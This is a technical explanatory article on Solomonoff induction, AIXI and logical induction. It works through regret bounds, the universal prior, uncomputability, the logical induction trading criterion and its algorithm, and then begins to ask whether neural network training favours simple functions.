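# Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical induction as guides for machine learning

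## What are the three ideals, and why can no machine use them as they stand?

Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical induction are mathematical definitions of ideal reasoning. Solomonoff induction defines ideal prediction by assigning a probability to each possible next symbol, given the start of any sequence. AIXI defines ideal action for an agent that collects rewards in a world it does not know in advance. Logical induction defines ideal belief about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published his theory of induction in 1964. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 by combining that theory with the mathematics of planning. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced logical induction in 2016.

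No machine can use any of the three ideals as it stands, but they still keep coming up in machine learning. Developers pretrain language models to predict the next piece of a text, which is the task Solomonoff's theory is about. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) lists several recent papers that use the theory to help explain why deep networks work.

### Predictors, log loss and mixtures

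Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can recast most problems of learning from data, including classification and curve-fitting, as continuing a sequence. The theory therefore needs only one kind of object, a predictor, which is a rule that takes the symbols so far and returns a probability for each possible next symbol.

Log loss is the usual way to score a predictor. When the next symbol arrives, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave that symbol, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, 99% gives about 0.014 bit and 1% gives about 6.6 bits, so log loss penalizes confident errors heavily.

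Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so a predictor's log losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the whole sequence. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns any predictor into a compressor whose output is almost exactly as many bits long as the predictor's total loss on the file. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, concludes from this that the training objective of language models is a compression objective.

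Suppose now that several predictors are on offer and nobody knows which is right. A Bayesian mixture gives predictor *i* a starting weight *w(i)*, with weights that sum to at most one, and averages:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

where $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability that predictor *i* gives the whole sequence *x*. After each symbol, the mixture multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability that this predictor gave the symbol, then rescales. Take two predictors of equal weight, one that always gives the symbol 1 a probability of 90% and one that always gives it 50%. The mixture starts at 70%. If a 1 arrives, the weights move to about 64% and 36%, and the next forecast rises to about 76%.

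Not knowing the right predictor costs surprisingly little. The proof, which Sterkenburg gives in a couple of lines, uses only the fact that a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so that $\xi(x) \ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w(i)}$$

The extra loss, or regret, has an upper bound that does not grow with the length of the sequence. If the true source of the data has prior weight $2^{-100}$, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than a forecaster who knew the source from the start. Over a million symbols, that is at most 0.0001 bit per symbol. A mixture of a million equally weighted predictors loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them.

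The inequality holds on every sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from. But all 100 bits of regret can occur in the first hundred symbols, so the bound is nearly useless for short data. Regret is also relative, so where every predictor in the pool does badly, the mixture may do badly too. The obvious remedy is a bigger pool, and Solomonoff proposed putting every computable predictor in it.

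### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

"Computable" here means computable by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A universal Turing machine can run any program given to it as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity *K(x)* of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print *x*. A million alternations of 0 and 1 have low complexity because a very short loop prints them. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since hardly any such list has a program much shorter than itself.

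Solomonoff's universal prior uses every program that fits, not only the shortest:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\;U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the universal machine and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program *p* in bits. The sum excludes programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) equivalently define *M(x)* as the probability that the machine's output begins with *x* when its input is uniformly random bits.

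The probability that the next symbol is 1 is then *M(x1)/M(x)*. Suppose the data so far are 01010101. One program prints 01 forever, and another prints it four times and then prints only 1s. If the programs are 20 and 30 bits long, the shorter one gets $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the other. Counting only these two programs, the odds that the next symbol is 0 are 1,024 to 1. Rathmanner and Hutter see in this both Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts and William of Ockham's preference for the simplest.

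*M* can also be written as a Bayesian mixture, so the regret bound applies to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) writes the universal prior as a mixture over a complete list of sources, in which source number *i* has weight $2^{-K(i)}$. The list covers all computable sources and some others that a computer can only approximate from below. A source that takes 100 bits to specify gets a weight of $2^{-100}$, so the regret is at most about 100 bits however long the data, as in the case above. Leike and Hutter also report a bound on the number of errors. If a forecaster who knows the source makes *E* errors, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most *E* plus a term of the order of $\sqrt{E}$.

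All of this depends on the choice of *U*, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. But any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so switching machines changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by no more than the length of an interpreter, and it shifts the regret bound by a similar amount. This constant does not depend on the data, but it can be large. An interpreter of 10,000 bits adds at most 0.01 bits per symbol over a million symbols. Over a thousand symbols, the limit is 10 bits per symbol, which is more than the 1 bit per symbol that blind guessing loses on binary data.

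*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) examines what justifies one set of weights over another. It considers a Solomonoff predictor whose machine also has access to an oracle, which represents the information available from a given vantage point. The paper proves that this predictor's regret against any rival is at most the algorithmic information that the rival already shares with the data, so a rival can predict better only if part of the answer was built into it. This is a real defence of the prior, but shared information is related to Kolmogorov complexity and has its own machine-dependent constant.

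### AIXI

A predictor only watches. An agent also acts, and its actions change what it sees next. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents AIXI as Solomonoff's theory extended to an agent that makes decisions in an unknown environment. The interaction runs in cycles. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, until a last cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action in one line:

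$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program *q* that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to the actions, and it gives each one the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is the universal prior applied to environments. The square bracket holds the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might return and select the best action at each later step, working back to the action to take now. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the computable environments that fit the past, with more weight on simpler environments.

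The formula can make the agent experiment when enough cycles remain to use what it learns. In a toy example, two programs still fit the history. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left lever gives 1 and the right lever gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the agent assigns it a probability of 80%. With one cycle left, the agent should pull the left lever, because it gives a certain 1 and the right lever gives an expected 0.6. With ten cycles left, pulling the left lever every time gives a total of 10. Trying the right lever once and then staying with whichever lever is better gives 9 with probability 80% and 30 with probability 20%, or 13.2 on average, so the agent tries the right lever.

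Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI in general needs no separate component for curiosity. They also explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In a particular environment, other agents may well do better, such as one designed for it.

### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about logic

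AIXI is uncertain about which program it faces, but not about what any given program would do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to a video-game player who may be unsure which game is on the screen but always knows how a given game responds to a given input. Real reasoners, human or machine, are uncertain about both.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty with an example. An observer knows which algorithm a computer runs but cannot predict its output. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, and no amount of thought will reveal how the coin fell, so somebody has to look. Or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which the observer could settle by thought alone but has not yet calculated. The second kind, uncertainty about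 what follows from facts one already has, is called logical uncertainty.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. It requires coherence, which means among other things that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since a true mathematical statement follows from anything. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

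Logical induction replaces the requirement of coherence at every moment with a weaker one, that no betting strategy computable in polynomial time (roughly, time that grows moderately with the size of the task) can make unlimited profits at limited risk against the reasoner's probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains the intuition that a clever trader could exploit a pattern the probabilities missed, so the reasoner has to learn every pattern that an efficient method can find. Such a reasoner becomes coherent in the limit, and if the late digits of π are hard to predict, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7.

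### How each ideal is out of reach

A quantity is uncomputable when no algorithm produces the exact answer, however long it runs. It is intractable when an algorithm exists but needs more time or memory than any real machine has. Better hardware helps with intractable problems but not with uncomputable ones.

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable. Computing *M(x)* exactly would require knowing which programs ever print *x*, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever finish. An algorithm can still approximate *M(x)* from below by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever program *p* has printed *x*. The total only rises, and it converges to *M(x)*, but one can never tell from it how much is still missing.

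The predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals. Both totals are still rising, so the estimate can go up or down, and Sterkenburg notes that a later estimate need not be more accurate than an earlier one. The predictor is therefore only limit-computable, which means that an algorithm gives guesses that converge to the answer without ever showing how close the current guess is. Getting a forecast requires stopping the algorithm at some point, and any stopping rule that a computer can follow turns the procedure into an ordinary computable predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

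AIXI inherits all this and adds planning. Hutter described it in 2012 as limit-computable, but in 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that the then-standard form of AIXI is not even limit-computable if the agent has an endless future. They give two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and proving two numbers equal is harder than finding which of two unequal numbers is larger. Second, the standard definition counted only rewards in futures that go on forever, although some of the programs in the mixture stop. An agent that counts all rewards and always comes within some small margin of the best value is limit-computable.

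No version of exact AIXI is computable. If one were, a computable environment could simulate it, give no reward as long as the agent did what the simulation predicted, and give full reward forever once the agent did anything else. An optimal agent there would eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

Even without the uncomputable part, AIXI's planning would be infeasible. With two actions and two possible responses per cycle, a complete search 100 cycles ahead has $4^{100}$ branches, or about $10^{60}$. Hutter concedes that AIXItl, a version that limits the running time and length of programs, is still intractable. Demski and Garrabrant raise a different problem, which no amount of computing power would solve. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of them could contain AIXI itself.

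Unlike the other two ideals, logical induction comes with an algorithm, but the algorithm is intractable. It finds each day's probabilities by brute-force search against a growing set of traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They do not state its running time, which depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. There is also no algorithm that can compute, for every provable statement, how long one must wait until its probability stays above 99% for good. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible for any theory rich enough to describe computations.

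### What an ideal can do for a field

A standard that nobody can meet may still be useful. Genewein and colleagues liken AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not translate directly into a recipe for a modern combustion engine. The analogy somewhat overstates AIXI's usefulness, because an engineer can calculate the thermodynamic limit on the efficiency of a particular engine, but nobody can calculate Solomonoff's loss on a particular file, let alone the best reward AIXI could earn in a particular task.

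An ideal might guide machine learning in three ways. It can lead someone to build a system or training method they would not otherwise have thought of, predict a result before anyone runs the experiment, or explain a known result. Whether an ideal influenced what people built is a question of historical record. Prediction is a more severe test, because a prediction can turn out wrong. Explanation after the fact is the easiest of the three, and the flexibility of these theories makes it easier still. Sterkenburg observes that, for any computable predictor, one can pick a universal machine and a set of finite limits that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor. A trained network's resemblance to the ideal therefore means little until someone has said what a network unlike the ideal would have done.

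## How does logical induction assign probabilities to statements that are not yet proved?

A coherent reasoner cannot be unsure of a digit of π or of the output of any program that finishes. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a step-by-step record of the run proves the output, so a coherent distribution must give the true output a probability of one. Such a distribution describes what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever, so it cannot help someone decide whether a long computation is worth running.

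Solomonoff induction has the same problem for a different reason. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π. The program makes no errors, so by the regret bound Solomonoff's predictor loses at most about 1,000 bits over the infinite sequence. It can give the correct digit a probability of one half or less at most about 1,000 times, and it eventually becomes nearly certain of each digit before seeing it. The program's weight depends only on its length, so a program that took a billion years per digit would get as much weight as one of the same length that took a microsecond.

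A reasoner with limited time should assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a very remote decimal digit of π is a 7. Its probabilities for the ten possible digits should add up to one, and each should move to zero or one if it ever finishes the calculation. A procedure can easily be right eventually. It can start by giving every sentence a probability of zero, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence's probability to one when it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues use this procedure to show that a guarantee about the limit is worth little, since the probability it gives a sentence is meaningless until it finds the proof.

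Earlier methods solved part of the problem. In 2012 Abram Demski published an algorithm whose probabilities become coherent in the limit, but it can give a provable sentence any probability until it finds the proof. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) adds constraints that apply earlier. For example, if a fast program lists triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true, then the three probabilities must come to sum to one, even if the proofs are far too long to find in time. But the paper notes that nothing in its conditions leads to a probability of 10% for each possible value of the $10^{100}$th digit of π. Other methods from the same period could learn such frequencies, but nobody yet knew how to combine the two abilities. Logical induction, which followed later in 2016, has both, and both follow from a single condition about betting.

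### Sentences as contracts

In logical induction, each sentence in a formal language has an imaginary contract that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Time is divided into numbered steps called days. On day *n*, the reasoner sets a price $P_n(\phi)$ for the contract on each sentence φ and must buy or sell any quantity at that price. The price is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true, so 70 cents means 70%.

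A deductive process slowly proves sentences and adds them to a growing list. $D_n$ is the finite set of sentences it has proved by day *n*. The standard example in Garrabrant and colleagues uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and lets $D_n$ contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner can see this list, and its task is to predict which sentences will be added later.

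A trader is a strategy for betting against the reasoner. For each day, it supplies a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day and returns how many contracts to buy or sell. Only efficient traders count, meaning those for which some program can write down the formula for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. One simple trader in the paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", buys the cheaper one and sells the other. It profits from any gap between the two prices without using any information about what φ means.

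A trader can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge without betting on anything else, whereas every member of Solomonoff's mixture has to predict the whole sequence.

The formulas must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price changes the quantity traded only slightly. This requirement is needed because of self-referential sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents, the contract pays a dollar, so everyone should buy. At 50 cents or more, it pays nothing, so everyone should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the reasoner could not set a price at which that trader makes no trade. But if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

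### What it means to exploit the reasoner

Many contracts stay unsettled for a long time, and some never settle, so the definition needs a way to value them. Call a world plausible on day *n* if it assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that agrees with $D_n$ and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". In each plausible world, a trader's holdings have a definite value. Now collect the values of the trader's holdings over all days and all plausible worlds:

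$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

Here $T_i$ is the trade on day *i*, including the cash paid or received, and *W* assigns a value to the total. The trader exploits the reasoner if this set is bounded below but not above, which means the trader has limited possible losses and unlimited possible gains.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one contract a day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence, it is false in some plausible worlds, so the trader could lose what it has spent. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has risked at most about 10 dollars. Its profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so it exploits the reasoner.

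A trader can profit even if its contracts never settle. For example, suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten contracts on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars.

A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if **no efficient trader exploits it**. Any sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. The criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book argument, a classic defence of probability theory on which a rational person's betting odds should not allow a bookmaker to guarantee a profit. That standard is too strict here, because a bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the bettor has not worked out. The logical induction criterion applies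 only to bookmakers who can find their bets efficiently, and it rules out only unlimited winnings.

### Why the price of a remote digit approaches ten cents

Let sentence *n* be the claim that the digit of π at the position given by the Ackermann function of *n* is a 7. This function outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials, so the sentences are easy to write down, but the deductive process needs longer and longer to settle them. Suppose the reasoner prices each sentence *n* at 20 cents on day *n*.

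A trader sells one contract for 20 cents. If the digit is not a 7, it keeps the 20 cents. If the digit is a 7, it pays out a dollar and is down 80 cents. With 7s turning up one time in ten, the average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.10$$

dollars per contract. After 1,000 settled contracts the trader is about 100 dollars ahead, and the gains have no limit.

To exploit the market, a trader must limit its possible losses. A trader that sold a contract every day would accumulate unsettled contracts, because the answers arrive ever later. In some plausible world all of those digits are 7s, so its possible losses would have no limit. The trader in the proof by Garrabrant and colleagues therefore never has more than one contract outstanding. After a sale, it waits until it can confirm that the deductive process has settled the question. This check may be slow, so the trader spends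 only *n* steps on it on day *n*. It may find out long after the question is settled, but it always finds out, and the definition sets no deadline for making money. The trader can also recover from early losses. If the first ten digits were all 7s, it would be down 8 dollars, but the long-run frequency of 7s would eventually let it make the money back.

The same argument works from below. At 5 cents, a trader that buys gains an average of 5 cents per contract. If the price is off by more than some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader can deal on just those days and exploit the reasoner. A logical inductor's price for sentence *n* on day *n* must therefore approach 10 cents. (The price of any one sentence still ends at zero or one, once the deductive process has computed the digit.)

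The argument has an assumption in it. The trader picks its own days, so 7s must make up a tenth of the digits on those days too. The theorem calls a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency *p* if the share of true ones tends to *p* on every infinite selection that an efficient, continuous rule could make, including rules that look at the market's prices. For such a sequence, provided a program can write down sentence *n* in time polynomial in *n* and each sentence is provable or refutable, the theorem states that

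$$P_n(\phi_n) \to p$$

The 10% figure assumes that the remote digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, meaning that no efficient method can predict them. The theorem does not prove this assumption. If an efficient method could pick out digits that were more likely to be 7s, 10% would be the wrong probability for those digits. A stronger version of the theorem allows the frequency to vary from day to day, which covers cases where the best available forecast is not a constant.

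### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are computable prices that no efficient trader can exploit, by giving an algorithm that finds them.

The algorithm needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can check in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists pairs of programs and polynomials. On day *n* it runs the program in each pair for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid trading formula by then, that trader makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.

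The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with different budgets, one for each whole number of dollars *b*. A copy with budget *b* can never lose more than *b* in any plausible world, because the algorithm scales down any trade that might overspend and shuts the copy down for good once its possible losses reach *b*. A copy that has made money can bet more. A trader that exploits the reasoner has bounded losses by definition, so its copy trades exactly as the original does if the budget is large enough.

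Next, the algorithm adds all the copies together into a single large trader. Trader number *k* with budget *b* gets the weight $2^{-k-b}$, and on day *n* only the first *n* traders take part. The worst possible loss of the combined trader is

$$\sum_{k} \sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars. If any single copy makes unlimited gains, the combined trader receives a fixed fraction of those gains and loses at most 2 dollars on everything else. It therefore exploits the reasoner whenever any efficient trader does. This is close to the argument for Bayesian mixtures, where the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. The reasoner now has only one opponent to worry about.

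The last step is to choose prices at which that opponent cannot profit. We start with a trial list of prices and work out what the combined trader would do at those prices. We then raise the price of each sentence by the number of contracts the trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between zero and one. Because the trading formulas are continuous, this adjustment is a continuous map from price lists to price lists, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At such a list, the combined trader buys only at one dollar and sells only at zero, and neither trade can make money.

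A small example shows how the fixed point combines traders' opinions. Suppose two traders trade contracts on one sentence. The first has weight 1/2 and buys $0.9 - p$ contracts at price *p*, and the second has weight 1/4 and buys $0.3 - p$, where a negative number means selling. Their combined demand is $0.525 - 0.75p$, which is zero at a price of 70 cents. At that price, the first trader's weighted purchase of 0.1 contracts matches the second's weighted sale.

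A fixed point may involve irrational prices, so the algorithm looks for a nearby list of fractions instead. It tries candidates until it finds a list at which the combined trader can gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars on day *n*, whichever sentences are true. Over all days, those gains add up to no more than a dollar. The combined trader therefore does not exploit the reasoner, so no efficient trader does either.

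Proofs affect prices only indirectly. The price-setting step works the same way whatever the deductive process has proved. New theorems affect prices by changing which worlds are plausible, and so how much each trader can still afford to bet, and through whatever the traders' own programs compute. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* acknowledges that this way of updating beliefs is not very transparent.

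### What happens in the limit

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved like the one about π, by assuming that the property fails and then describing an efficient trader that would make unlimited money from the failure.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit, $P_\infty(\phi)$. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each cycle.

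The limiting prices are also coherent. Every provable sentence has a limiting price of one, and every refutable sentence has a limiting price of zero. If φ and ψ provably cannot both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices.

Some sentences are neither provable nor refutable from the axioms, and their limiting prices lie strictly between zero and one. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the axioms do not refute φ, then $P_\infty(\phi)$ is at least $C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$, where *C* is a fixed positive constant and $\kappa(\phi)$ is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler sentences have a higher bound. Sentences about new symbols that do not appear in the axioms can represent empirical data, such as a string of bits. The limiting prices give any such string *x* a probability of at least a constant times Solomonoff's *M(x)*, so in the limit a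 logical inductor can also do what Solomonoff induction does, which is predict data.

A logical inductor's limiting prices give the complete set of axioms of Peano arithmetic a positive probability. Solomonoff's universal prior does not, if we apply it to arithmetic by numbering all the sentences and treating their truth values as a sequence of bits. The probability it gives to the axioms together goes to zero as more of them are included, so the conditional probabilities may be badly behaved when we condition on more and more axioms.

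### What "timely" means

Demski's algorithm was already coherent in the limit, so the main advance lies in what happens before a proof arrives. Suppose a program can write down the sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3, \ldots$, taking time polynomial in *n* to produce the *n*th, and suppose that every one of them is a theorem. Then

$$P_n(\phi_n) \to 1$$

By the theorem, the price of sentence *n* on day *n* approaches one as *n* grows, however long the proofs are. For example, the deductive process might need 1 day to prove the first sentence, 10 for the second and 100 for the third, and at that rate a billion days for the tenth.

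Consider a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, where this general fact cannot be proved from the axioms. It can be proved for each particular input by running the program. A logical inductor learns to assign a probability close to 1 to "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" by day *n*, long before the run would finish. Its probabilities for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also come to add up to 1, even if it cannot predict which is correct. Its probabilities likewise come to satisfy any provable linear inequalities among truth values that an efficient program can write down. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing new ones before checking them.

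The paper describes such learning as happening "in a timely manner", and gives the phrase an exact meaning. Prices for a sequence of sentences approach target values $p_n$ in a timely manner if, for every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a day *N* such that

$$|P_n(\phi_n) - p_n| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n > N$$

Matching sentence *n* with day *n* is a harmless convention. A program that can list the sentences efficiently can also list every second one, or only those whose numbers are squares. Applying the theorem to those shorter lists shows that the reasoner eventually handles two new sentences a day, or sentence number $n^2$ by day *n*.

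The definition, however, sets no limit on how large *N* may be. For a given sequence and a margin of 1%, the pattern might start to hold on day 50 or on day $10^{50}$, and either would count as timely. The criterion alone guarantees nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day, because one of the theorems shows that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. For example, one could set every price to zero on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and the market would still satisfy the criterion.

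### Calibration

The results so far show that a logical inductor learns real patterns. Calibration concerns the opposite error, which is seeing patterns that are not there. Take a sequence of sentences that a program can list efficiently, each of them provable or refutable, and look only at the days on which the price of that day's sentence lies between, say, 75 and 85 cents. If there are infinitely many such days and the share of true sentences among them settles down to some value, that value lies between 75% and 85%. (The exact statement softens the edges of the price range, to keep the traders continuous.)

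If the share of true sentences never settles down, the theorem guarantees only that the share comes arbitrarily close to the price range again and again. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether one remote digit of π is even. A reasoner that cannot predict the digit should price every sentence at 50 cents. But if the block of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the 1,111 sentences so far are true, and if the next block turns out false, at most 10% of the 11,111 are. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time, even though its prices are reasonable.

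A reasoner can also fake calibration. If its "80%" claims come true only 70% of the time, it can fix the average by adding some claims it is sure of and calling those 80% as well. The paper therefore proves a stronger property, called unbiasedness. Suppose an efficient rule selects infinitely many sentences from the sequence, possibly using the prices. If the reasoner's average error on those sentences converges, it converges to zero, so no efficient rule can select a group of sentences that the reasoner persistently overrates or underrates.

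Feedback improves the guarantee further. If the chosen sentences are far enough apart that a polynomial-time program can learn the outcome of each one before the next forecast is due, the average error goes to zero even if the frequencies don't converge.

### Halting, consistency and self-reference

Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will finish, but his theorem doesn't rule out assigning good probabilities to whether it will. Suppose a program efficiently lists machines together with their inputs. There are three cases.

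- If every machine on the list halts on its input, the price of "machine *n* halts" on day *n* approaches one, however long the machines take.
- If every machine provably runs forever, the price approaches zero.
- If every machine runs forever but the axioms cannot prove it, the limiting price of "this machine halts" stays above zero for each such machine. But for any computable function *f*, the price of "machine *n* halts within *f(n)* steps" on day *n* approaches zero.

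A reasoner that priced every sentence at a dollar would get the first case right. One that priced every sentence at zero would get the second right, along with the third case's claim about *f(n)* steps, but it would wrongly rule out that the machine in the third case ever halts. Getting all three cases right together is harder. In the third case, a logical inductor never rules out that the machine will halt, but it learns not to expect this within any length of time that anyone can specify. These results are consistent with Turing's theorem because they concern whole sequences of machines and give no date by which the prices become reliable.

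A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to believe, for any computable *f*, that no proof of a contradiction has *f(n)* symbols or fewer. But if the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency, so the inductor never becomes certain of it. More generally, its probability for a "for every *x*" statement may not approach 1 even if every instance is confirmed. Human mathematicians do better at this, but the shortcoming is partly unavoidable. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no method with computable approximations can generalize from instances to universal statements, avoid certainty about unprovable sentences and satisfy even a weak form of coherence all at once.

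Sentences can also refer to the logical inductor's own prices. If sentence *n* is true exactly when its price on day *n* is below 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be below 80 cents. A logical inductor also learns to set its current price for a sentence equal to the price it expects to set later. If it kept expecting further computation to raise the price, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later.

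### Running time and convergence rates

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote their definitions for clarity, not speed, and they give no figure for the algorithm's running time. If the combined trader deals in 100 sentences, the algorithm has to search among roughly $10^{200}$ ways to price them in whole cents. The permitted profit halves each day, so whole cents soon become too coarse. The budgeting step also has to consider every plausible assignment of true and false to those sentences, and there may be as many as $2^{100}$.

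The polynomial-time limit on traders is convenient but not essential. Restricting them to, say, $n^2$ steps gives a faster logical inductor that misses more patterns. But no version of the algorithm can be directed at a single question. Anyone who wants a probability for one conjecture has to wait while the algorithm works through its traders in a fixed order, and most of them have nothing to do with the conjecture.

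For every logical inductor, no algorithm can compute the length of the wait in general. To see why, suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin ε and return a day *f* such that, if φ is provable, its price stays above 1 − ε from then on. We could then decide whether φ is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin ε and a day after the corresponding *f* on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If φ is not provable, its limiting price is below one, so the second search succeeds. This would decide provability in finite time, which is impossible for a theory that can describe computations.

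The result rules out a single computable bound for all sentences, but useful bounds may exist for narrower classes, such as statements about programs of a known kind. It also leaves open how much faster the prices could converge if the reasoner spent more time on each day's calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues expect every logical inductor to have some trade-off between calculation time and speed of convergence, and they list measuring it as an open problem.

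## Does training a neural network favour simple explanations, as Solomonoff's prior does?

Solomonoff's prior favours short programs by definition, but the usual way of training a neural network includes no such rule. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output, also called parameters) in the direction that reduces the loss on the training data, with no penalty for complexity. A large network can even learn randomly assigned labels, so for almost any training set, a huge number of weight settings fit the data perfectly but do badly on everything else. Trained networks nevertheless tend to generalize, meaning they also do well on new data. One possible explanation is that training implicitly favours simple functions in a way that resembles Solomonoff's prior.

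### Charging for the length of a model

Some researchers have tried to write the preference into the training itself. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, trace this effort back to Solomonoff's theory, which inspired the minimum description length principle that Jorma Rissanen published in 1978. For data *D*, the principle selects the model *h* that minimizes

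$$L(h) - \log_2 P(D \mid h)$$

where *L(h)* is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and the second term is the model's log loss on the data. A model that takes 500 more bits to describe than its rival must save more than 500 bits of log loss to win. Solomonoff's predictor averages over every program, whereas Rissanen's principle picks a single model. It also lets the user choose the description language, which makes *L(h)* computable but makes the result depend on that choice.

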